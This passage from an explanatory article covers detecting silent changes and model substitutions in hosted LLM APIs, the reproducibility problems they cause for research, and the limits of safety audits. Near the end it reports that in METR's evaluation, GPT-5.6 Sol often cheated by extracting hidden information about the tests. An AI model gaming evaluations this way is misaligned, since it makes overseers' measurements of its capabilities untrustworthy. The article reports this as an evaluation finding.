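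It is also hard to confirm that the 37 were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes they had detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Testing repeatedly without drowning in alarms

Another way to limit false alarms is to let evidence build up over time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each prompt that the model's behavior has shifted. The bets are set up so that the gambler can't expect to profit if it hasn't. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how many bets the gambler makes. The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's total reaches $20.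 On 189 unchanged endpoints, this would allow about nine false alarms in total, instead of more than 200 a day.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses related statistics. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts and converts the first token of each reply into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. A permutation test compares the results with a baseline. The system accumulates evidence from successive comparisons, declares a change when that evidence is strong enough, and then starts again with a new baseline.

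In controlled tests, researchers swapped, upgraded or compressed the model, or replaced the inference software, and Stability Monitor detected each change at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but the experiments were too few to show much about how often false alarms would occur over years of monitoring.

Results for Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct depended heavily on who hosted it. In November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm. Outputs can shift constantly when a provider sends requests to several kinds of hardware, so DeepInfra probably wasn't replacing the model every few hours. Counting separate changes isn't very meaningful when outputs shift this way.

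### Prompts on the border

The one major drawback of logprob tracking is that most providers don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and only 164 (23%) returned logprobs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the output tokens. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

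Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "No" exactly the same score, so each has a probability of 50%. A small change to the model then raises the score of "Yes" by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" rises to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 it rises above 99.99%, so a model that gave each answer half the time now almost always answers "Yes".

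If "Yes" had started a full point ahead, the model would have answered "Yes" almost every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the change. So a low temperature makes ordinary prompts useless for detecting changes and border inputs extremely useful.

The researchers proved this in general. In the case of two tokens, their measure of how easily the best possible test can detect a small change reduces to:

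SNR² = p(1 − p) g² / T²

Here *p* is the probability of "Yes", *T* is the temperature, and *g* is how quickly the change to the weights moves the two scores apart. If the two scores are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so dividing by T² makes the signal grow without limit. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero much faster than T² does, and the signal vanishes.

Near-ties behave like ties because the chips round the scores and random variation between identical requests blurs small differences. Exact ties should almost never occur, since scores can take so many values. B3IT finds near-ties by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping the ones that get more than one answer. Three tries will expose a perfect tie 75% of the time. For most of the endpoints, B3IT needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find a border input.

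The monitor then sends each border input 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check needs only three requests for each of five border inputs. The monitor compares the answers with the baseline using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If "Yes" and "No" used to appear equally often and now only "Yes" appears, the distance is 0.5.

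On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competitor that uses only output tokens, a version of MET at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for about the same money and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT is more expensive than logprob tracking, but cheap enough for a single researcher to watch hundreds of endpoints.

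To see how widely B3IT works, the researchers searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78% of them. On two other endpoints, both on Amazon Bedrock, the model reasoned before answering and the provider hid the reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. This could seriously limit B3IT on the most capable models, which usually reason before answering. B3IT also depends on the temperature setting, which Google has deprecated in its Gemini API.

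*Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that many endpoints behaved differently at exactly temperature zero than at temperatures just above it, though Chauvin isn't sure why. Providers' software may treat zero as a special case. If so, B3IT could miss a fault that affects only ordinary sampling.

In a field test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. With perfect ties, an unchanged model would give the same answer three times in a row to all five prompts in about one check out of 1,000. They made about 1,200 checks, so they could expect about one false reading by chance. To rule this out, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

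Eight endpoints met this condition. One of the changes matches a public announcement. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Two more changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, and the researchers suspect the other two companies made a similar swap. The other five changes have no known explanation.

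Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate from logprob tracking. This difference doesn't show that changes have become more frequent, because the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, and eight events are too few for a precise rate. Both figures cover mainly model names that customers might expect to stay fixed, and aliases can change much more often. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases behind the alias deepseek-chat in 19 months, or about one every two months.

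### What an alarm leaves open

A customer cannot use any of these methods to find out what has changed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. That is a much smaller event than Together replacing one model with another, but both appear as a shift in the first token. In one of the 37 cases from logprob tracking, at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

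The size of the shift is a poor measure of how much a change matters to users. Running the model on a different chip might noticeably change the response to "x" without making any answer worse, while a new safety filter that blocks questions about abortion might not affect that response at all. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could shorten a model's answers at busy times without changing the first token.

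Hourly checks would probably also have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, when it affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A monitor sending one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day, and one odd reply among 24 would barely change the average.

Learning whether a change matters requires testing the behavior that people care about. In the 2024 auditing test, the user chooses what to score, such as how toxic the replies are, and sets a tolerance so that only a larger shift should trigger an alarm. But the test runs each prompt through both the old model and the new one, and an outsider may no longer have access to the old one.

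Outsiders can also track a model's answers on particular subjects. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe their project AI Watchman, which asks models about hundreds of social and political topics every week. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 seemed to start refusing more requests related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to normal within a week.

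This is much more informative than a shift in the response to "x", because it shows which users might be affected. It still doesn't show why the refusals increased. OpenAI might have adjusted a filter because of the news, or the increase might be unintentional. With hundreds of topics measured every week, some refusal rates will also jump by chance, and Metaxa and Engler caution that their data can't prove a cause.

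The two kinds of monitoring work well together. A cheap test can run every hour and, when it detects a possible change, trigger a larger set of questions that test medical advice, code, refusals or whatever else the user depends on. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using logprob tracking this way.

These methods depend on providers not interfering. A company that wanted to hide a change could recognize requests consisting of the letter "x" and keep answering them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, since other prompts could expose the inconsistency and the discovery would do more damage than the change itself. Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which ruled out requests for a single output token there, though not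 on OpenAI's own API.

Terms of service can also hinder outside monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of nine model developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build or support competing products. Researchers who monitor these models may therefore risk losing their accounts.

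Finally, monitoring can detect a change only if it began before the change. A patient who received bad advice from a chatbot in March can't find out in June whether the model changed the week of the advice unless somebody was already testing it in March and kept the results.

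## Can an outsider tell which model is being served?

Logprob tracking and B3IT compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't catch a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. A company that advertised Llama 3 but had always run a heavily compressed copy of it would look stable. To test the company's claim, an auditor needs a *reference*, a source of replies that the auditor trusts to come from the advertised model.

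For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights and run them as a reference. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the only reference is usually the developer's own API, so the auditor can check whether a reseller's outputs match OpenAI's but has no independent reference for checking OpenAI itself.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the provider and the reference, then tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution. Their test, MET, did poorly on the tiny changes in TinyChange, but replacing a whole model is a much bigger change.

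MET measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same character. It then computes a distance:

D = (average similarity within the reference's replies) + (average similarity within the provider's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose two replies from the reference model agree in 20 positions on average, and so do two replies from the provider. If the provider is serving the same model, a reference reply and a provider reply should also agree in about 20 positions, so the distance D is about 0. If they agree in only 15, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would produce a distance at least this large.

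In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, MET had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked models. (A watermark slightly favors certain words so that software can recognize the text later.) MET always detected a swap to a different model unless the two models were closely related. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B about 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. The outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't show that Perplexity was running another model, because its replies to the same prompt seemed less varied than the reference's, and a lower temperature would also have that effect. Together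 AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded the company.

### Prompts that look like ordinary use

Few customers send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could recognize MET's requests and answer only those with the genuine model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't repeat prompts. The auditor sends the provider 100 different prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, once each. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 replies with a local copy of the model, then ranks the provider's reply among them by how predictable its words are to that copy. If the provider runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the provider's 100 replies should land in each tenth. If 30 land in the least predictable tenth,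 the provider is probably running something else.

The researchers simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a version of the model with 4-bit weights. Averaged over these proportions, the rank-based test detected the 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for MET. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two tests did about equally well. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions, which differ less from the original.

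The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting. Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of replies from Mistral 7B, which shifted every later character by one position. MET flagged that endpoint in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the space was restored.

Even if an auditor uses ordinary prompts, a provider might notice an account that always cuts replies off at 30 tokens, as the auditor did in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-5.

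### Resellers

Resellers of expensive closed models are probably the most tempted to cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and they don't document where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who do not clearly identify themselves run 15 of these services.

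The researchers tested eight models at three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. At two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like DeepSeek's cheaper non-reasoning model.

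These 11 failures are weaker evidence of fraud than they seem. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and such a substitution is unlikely to save the provider money. Estimates of LLMmap's error rate also differ widely. Zhang and colleagues tested it on models they ran themselves and found that it wrongly failed 3% of honest endpoints, which would mean less than one false failure in 24. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared LLMmap with their own method in *KBF* and found that it wrongly failed 5 of 16, which would mean seven or eight in 24.

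The worst drop in quality was at the three resellers' endpoints, all of which LLMmap identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. The resellers may have run the right model with less reasoning or with its answers cut short, or they may all have used the same faulty supplier. LLMmap could also have missed a substitution.

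Fang and colleagues base their own test on obscure facts. Most models give the same answers about common facts, and a model asked about something too obscure tends to guess differently each time. The test uses questions in between, which one model keeps answering the same way, sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer differently. GPT-5.4, for example, consistently gives 126°C as the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane.

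To build the test, the auditor asks the official model for obscure facts and keeps the ones it repeats when asked again under different settings. The auditor then asks all the questions once more to measure how often the model contradicts itself. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted itself on 4.3% of its 681 questions. That measurement could be low by chance, so the auditor allows for a true rate of a little over 6%. A reseller fails if its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that. The Opus answers differed 19.7% of the time at one reseller and 47.9% at another.

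The researchers tried this on every pairing of 16 models. The test detected all 155 substitutions they considered economically relevant, meaning the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls, but a test with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16. A later round with newer models added 28 controls, again without a false alarm. Once the questions exist, testing a reseller's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

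The test flagged seven of 28 endpoints at real resellers, and six of those seven were selling Claude. Seven platforms offered the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus 4.6 failed the test on five of these platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. We would expect this pattern if resellers were substituting cheaper models to cut costs, but Fang and colleagues caution that they have not established the cause.

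### When an honest provider fails the test

An honest provider's outputs can also differ from the reference. In the earlier example, a model answered "Yes" 73% of the time, and slight retraining lowered this to 69%. Suppose a reseller's endpoint answers "Yes" 69% of the time. The reseller may have swapped in the retrained model, or it may be running the original at temperature 1.25, which gives exactly the same probability.

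Statisticians call this a *composite null hypothesis* problem. The null hypothesis, which the auditor assumes until the evidence contradicts it, is that the provider is honest. It is composite because an honest provider could be using many different temperatures, hidden prompts and number formats, and the auditor has to rule out all of them. Gao and colleagues dealt with a small version of this problem by accepting both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate and flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both. This limits false alarms, but every configuration an auditor accepts also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to avoid detection.

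Fang and colleagues tested five models in six ordinary setups, such as a customer-support prompt with a temperature of 0.3. MET wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials and LLMmap in 19, while the test based on obscure facts never did. Such settings barely change the probability of a firmly memorized answer. If its score is 5 points ahead of the only alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 lowers its probability from 99.3% to 98.2%. But this also means a reseller could probably add a hidden prompt promoting its own products and still pass the test.

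The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is much more sensitive to settings. It asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, 50 times for each of five prompts, and relies on models differing in which options they choose most often. It distinguished 16 models well, and the researchers estimated that an audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. But when they added a system prompt asking for direct answers, the test flagged an unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits.

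Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate honest variation from a provider that swaps only some of its replies. A higher temperature makes all the replies a little more surprising to the advertised model, whereas a partial swap leaves most replies alone and makes a few very surprising. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and gives each reply a score:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

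Here *sₜ* is the surprise of token *t* (its negative logprob), and *Hₜ* and *σₜ²* are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model. A reply with a z of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The auditor finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which cancels most of the legitimate variation, and counts the replies that still score above 3.

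The auditor sets the limit by generating replies locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations and choosing a number that each would exceed at most 5% of the time. The limits in the main tests were between five and eight replies out of 200. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short test, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

The table shows how often the method detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests and replies of up to 400 tokens.

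| Substitute | 5% of replies swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model on two different platforms, so how a company runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks. A reseller that used the older model on the developer's platform for a quarter of its replies would almost always go undetected.

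The results also depend on which configurations the auditor counts as honest. Some providers apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues didn't count these penalties as honest, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short replies. Another provider openly documents that its endpoint adds a system prompt, and the method flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A statistical test can't determine whether that endpoint is still serving "the same model", because that depends on what the provider promised.

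### What replies can't show

Outsiders who are certain of a difference in outputs may still not know its cause. Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that outputs alone generally aren't enough to tell whether a behavior comes from a model's weights or from something the provider does while the model is running.

The proof is short. Let *P(w)* be the original model's probability for token *w*, and *Q(w)* the probability that users actually get. A provider can turn *P* into *Q* by adding this amount to the score of each token before sampling:

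log(Q(w) / P(w))

The adjustment only requires the original model to give some probability to every token that *Q* allows. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the provider would subtract 0.06 from the score of "Yes" and add 0.14 to the score of "No" to get from 73% to 69%. But a different model could also produce *Q* without any adjustment. The same 69% therefore has three possible causes, and an outsider could not tell them apart from any number of replies to that prompt.

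The proof is correct, but it allows adjustments of unlimited complexity. To make GPT-4o mini imitate GPT-5 on every prompt, a provider would need GPT-5's probabilities for every possible text, and would gain nothing over running GPT-5 itself. Simpler causes leave patterns across prompts. A temperature of 1.25 shrinks the gap between any two scores by a fifth on every prompt, while retraining would shrink some gaps and widen others. An auditor who assumes the cause is simple can therefore rule out some explanations. With open weights, the auditor can also test which hidden prompts reproduce the difference. Camargo accepts that information such as open weights and logprobs can make the problem much smaller.

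An auditor can sometimes name a likely substitute too. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 50 requests were enough to pick the right model from 15 candidates 99.9% of the time, but the right model was always among the candidates and always ran with its usual settings.

Camargo's argument matters most when an innocent cause and an improper one would produce the same outputs. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of running shoe. An auditor can ask it to compare that brand with a rival many times, in both orders, and establish that it favors the brand. The brand may have had better reviews in the training data, or it may have paid the provider to make its name more likely to appear. Camargo does not claim that any major provider sells such influence. To find out whether one did, an investigator would need its contracts and the code that adjusts the model's scores for possible next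 words.

Other questions also require evidence from inside the provider. An audit measures only how the provider treats the auditor's requests, so finding out what share of all customers got a substitute model requires routing records. Showing that the substitution was deliberate might require internal messages.

With closed models, outsiders also lack a trusted reference for comparison. If OpenAI quietly compressed GPT-6 Astra for everyone, an honest reseller's service would still match OpenAI's API, so comparing the two would not reveal the change. An inspector would need a trusted copy of the original weights or proof of which weights were running. Even that might not settle a dispute over one past answer. If both versions could plausibly have written it, the inspector would need an output record.

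## What do silent changes do to research, audits and accountability?

Scientific studies, safety tests and lawsuits about chatbots depend on answers a model has already given. If the company has since changed the serving configuration, anyone who rechecks those answers may be testing a different system.

### Rerunning published research

Suppose a political scientist asks GPT-5.5 to label 10,000 speeches as populist or not, and finds that opposition parties give more populist speeches. The scientist can *repeat the run* by sending the same requests again to see whether the same labels come back. A colleague can try to *reproduce the result* by using the study's data, code and model to get the same numbers, or try to *replicate the finding* by testing the conclusion on new speeches or with another model. Different fields use these words in conflicting ways. For example, *Replicability, Reproducibility,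 and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) uses "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model.

If OpenAI changes the model, the labels may differ for reasons other than chance, and a colleague who fails to reproduce the result can't tell whether the author made a mistake. If OpenAI retires the model, nobody can generate the labels again. Researchers can still try to replicate the finding with another model or with human readers, but if the new study disagrees with the old one, they can't go back to the original model to find out why.

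Retired models are a common obstacle to reproducing research. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce software-engineering studies. Of 69 that used OpenAI's services, only five were fit for reproduction, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of them. One relied mostly on code-davinci-002, which was no longer available. Another named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text but not in its code, so the researchers ran a later version. Changed and retired models only partly explain the failures, because the original papers also left out details such as the versions of other software used.

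Models can disappear before a study of them gets through peer review. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured fifteen hosted models between May 30 and June 11, 2026, and found ten of them gone when it checked again on August 17. The study treats its results for one of the missing models, Gemma 3 12B, as impossible to re-examine. That seems a little too pessimistic, because Google publishes Gemma's weights. A reviewer could download and run them, though perhaps not with the same number format and software as the host.

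Much medical research on LLMs is at risk of becoming impossible to reproduce. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that counted over 4,600 peer-reviewed papers testing LLMs for clinical use, published between January 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds of the models in those studies were ChatGPT or related OpenAI models, and OpenAI eventually shuts down old snapshots.

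A model's answers can vary over time while it is still available. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) gave the same models the same labeling tasks repeatedly over several months. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the labels varied enough to affect later statistical estimates and their statistical significance. The commercial models' labels varied more from round to round than those of crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks), while labels from a Llama model the researchers had installed locally varied less.

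The Llama result suggests that the instability comes largely from using a model hosted by someone else, rather than from language models in general. The comparison with people is weaker because, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object, Barrie and colleagues measured human variation within a single pool of workers but compared several language models. Human coders from several separate pools might have disagreed more.

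It is hard to say how much of this variation comes from silent changes. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI models on a materials-science task for 18 months. Performance varied by 9% for GPT-4 and 43% for GPT-4o. Even a model fine-tuned for the task (given extra training on it) varied by 13%. The study can't separate changes made by OpenAI from ordinary randomness.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest accounting for randomness by comparing distributions of results instead of single results. They ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 three times on a task about political advertising and got F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, with an average of 0.513 and a standard deviation of about 0.001. They propose counting a replication as successful if it falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations, which here would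 mean a score between about 0.511 and 0.515. Three runs are too few for a reliable margin, but if someone later got 0.49, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Someone using a downloaded model could then look for a difference in the software or settings, but someone using a hosted model would have no way to check whether the provider had changed something.

Two versions of a model with similar scores can still lead to different findings. They can make the same number of mistakes but on different speeches, and a few changed labels can shift a statistical result if they fall on influential cases.

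*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* shows how much research results can depend on the model. Three leading models rated how exposed various jobs are to AI, using the same instructions and task list, and the highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. When the researchers used the ratings to estimate AI's effects on local labor markets, the county-level estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, and positive but not significant with another's. These researchers switched models on purpose, but anyone using gemini-2.5-pro for a similar project on December 1, 2026, who had missed Google's notice would have switched midway without knowing it.

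### When the measuring tool changes

Researchers also use hosted models as measuring tools. Google's Perspective API scores how toxic text is, and for years researchers used it to compare language models. They had each model continue the same prompts, then sent the results to Perspective for scoring.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with the Perspective API in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Because the texts had not changed, any difference in the scores had to come from the API. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of about 100,000 sentences published in 2020. Perspective had originally rated 21,744 of its prompts as toxic, but in February 2023 it rated only 11,676 of them as toxic, 46% fewer.

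Next they rescored texts from HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of the old ones. The toxicity scores of 13 of the 37 models changed, which moved 24 models up or down the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its texts were the same. HELM was only about six months old, but in that time a newly added model could have looked less toxic than an older one even if both had produced the same text.

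The changes also affected research on making models less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a technique that had appeared only a few months earlier, its score on the main measure of toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They had taken the competing methods' scores from an older paper, as UDDIA's researchers had, and those scores changed by different amounts. A method can therefore seem to beat its competitors partly because it was measured later.

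Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such a large drop. Perspective's maintainers had warned that they couldn't notify users of every update and that scores might change unannounced. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore everything.

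### Drift audits, archives and open weights

*Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes something similar for machine-learning research. It argues that ICML, one of the field's main conferences, should require a *drift-audit artifact* from authors whose main claims depend on hosted models. This is a small package containing test requests (probes), a machine-readable record of how the authors got their results, and a script for rerunning the probes later.

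The probes test properties that should stay the same. In a study that extracts diagnoses from medical records, one probe might check that the model answers in the required data format, and another that it doesn't refuse to read a record that mentions drug use. If a reader gets different results a year later, the script can show whether the model has started refusing such records. If it has, the reader has a reason to suspect the API before suspecting the authors.

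The reader learns less if all the probes pass, however, because the model might still return every answer in the right format while diagnosing depression twice as often as before. Authors could reduce this risk by including a sample of the study's own questions among the probes. The script will also stop working once the provider retires the model.

The position paper also asks providers to publish machine-readable changelogs, which would help readers find the cause of a difference. It predicts that its proposals would make replications more stable and help researchers work out faster why a result no longer reproduces. The second prediction is more convincing, because detecting a change doesn't undo it.

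Researchers could avoid much of the problem by using open-weight models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that downloaded weights stay fixed, so anyone with enough computing power can test the same model again. They advise researchers to record the hardware and software they used and to keep their own copy of the weights, since developers can also update or withdraw open-weight models.

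Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes. If a researcher wants to show that an AI system can prove a theorem, and mathematicians can check the proof, it doesn't matter whether the system still exists. A claim that one model is more accurate than another is different, because readers will assume the claim still holds the next time they use those models.

But many important questions are about the closed products themselves. To find out whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous diet advice, researchers have to test ChatGPT, not Llama. Michaelov and colleagues say providers could help by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving assurances that people can trust. As of March 2026, they knew of no provider that offered all three.

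For studies of closed products, the simplest protection is to save and publish the raw outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the drift in Perspective only because earlier researchers had released the texts. Saved outputs also let other people correct labeling errors or redo the statistics after the model is gone. But they don't prove that the named model wrote them or that the researchers included the inconvenient ones. They also aren't enough when a new question requires running the model again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recounts that Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, although their data and code were still open to inspection.

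If a conference could require only one of these measures, it should probably require saved outputs, because they stay useful after the model is retired. Adding a drift audit takes little extra work and helps while the API is still running.

### From a passed test to a safe product

People who test a model for safety usually want to draw a conclusion about the product that customers will use. To get from "this configuration passed" to "the deployed system is safe", they have to assume that:

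- the tests would have caught dangerous behavior
- customers get the configuration that was tested
- the company doesn't later change it in a way that matters
- the company treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 typical medical questions to a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. If the chatbot answered dangerously 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 1,000 would be only about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. A week later, the company adds a line to the system prompt asking for short answers, and the chatbot begins to leave out warnings about drug interactions. The audit was correct for the old configuration, but the 0.3% limit doesn't apply to the new one. The new configuration might be just as safe, but only another test would show whether it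 is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates how hard it can be to connect test results with a particular product. The card compares GPT-5.6 with older models but takes the older models' scores from recent snapshots, which may differ from the versions that OpenAI tested at launch. Suppose an older model passed 96% of safety tests at launch and its latest snapshot passes 94%. A new model that passes 95% would look like an improvement, although it does worse than the older model did at launch. OpenAI expects such differences between versions of a model to be slight, but differences between successive models are often slight too. The card also warns that the tests and the graders change over time.

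OpenAI ran the card's tests for disallowed content without the filters and other safeguards around the model. This is cautious, since a model that behaves well without filters will usually be at least as safe with them. But for cyberattacks, OpenAI relies partly on safeguards outside the model's training. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that it will keep reducing their effect on harmless users. If it does this by loosening a filter, the launch tests of that filter will no longer apply to the product. OpenAI says it will keep testing after release, which could catch a mistake, but outsiders would still need to know which tests apply to which version of the filter.

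The card also describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior after launch. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the final reply in each. From these replies it forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. After launch, the company can compare such forecasts with real conversations. It had made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not check them fairly, because it had since changed the simulation method. Changes to a test method, like silent changes to a model, can therefore make it hard to compare test results with the deployed system's behavior.

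METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, independently evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint (the weights saved at the end of training) and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without safeguards. This is useful because readers know that METR did not test an early draft. But METR can't confirm through API access alone that the checkpoint was the final one or that OpenAI later served the same weights to customers.

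METR's results also show that a measurement can depend on more than the weights. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR believes the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a new system prompt could change the result considerably even with the same weights. METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight", partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions.

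Companies sometimes submit a different model for testing than the one they release. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The version Meta released to the public later ranked far lower. Meta had described the tested model as experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. People noticed the difference quickly because they could download the released model and compare the two, which would have been much harder with a closed model.

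### The chatbot election test

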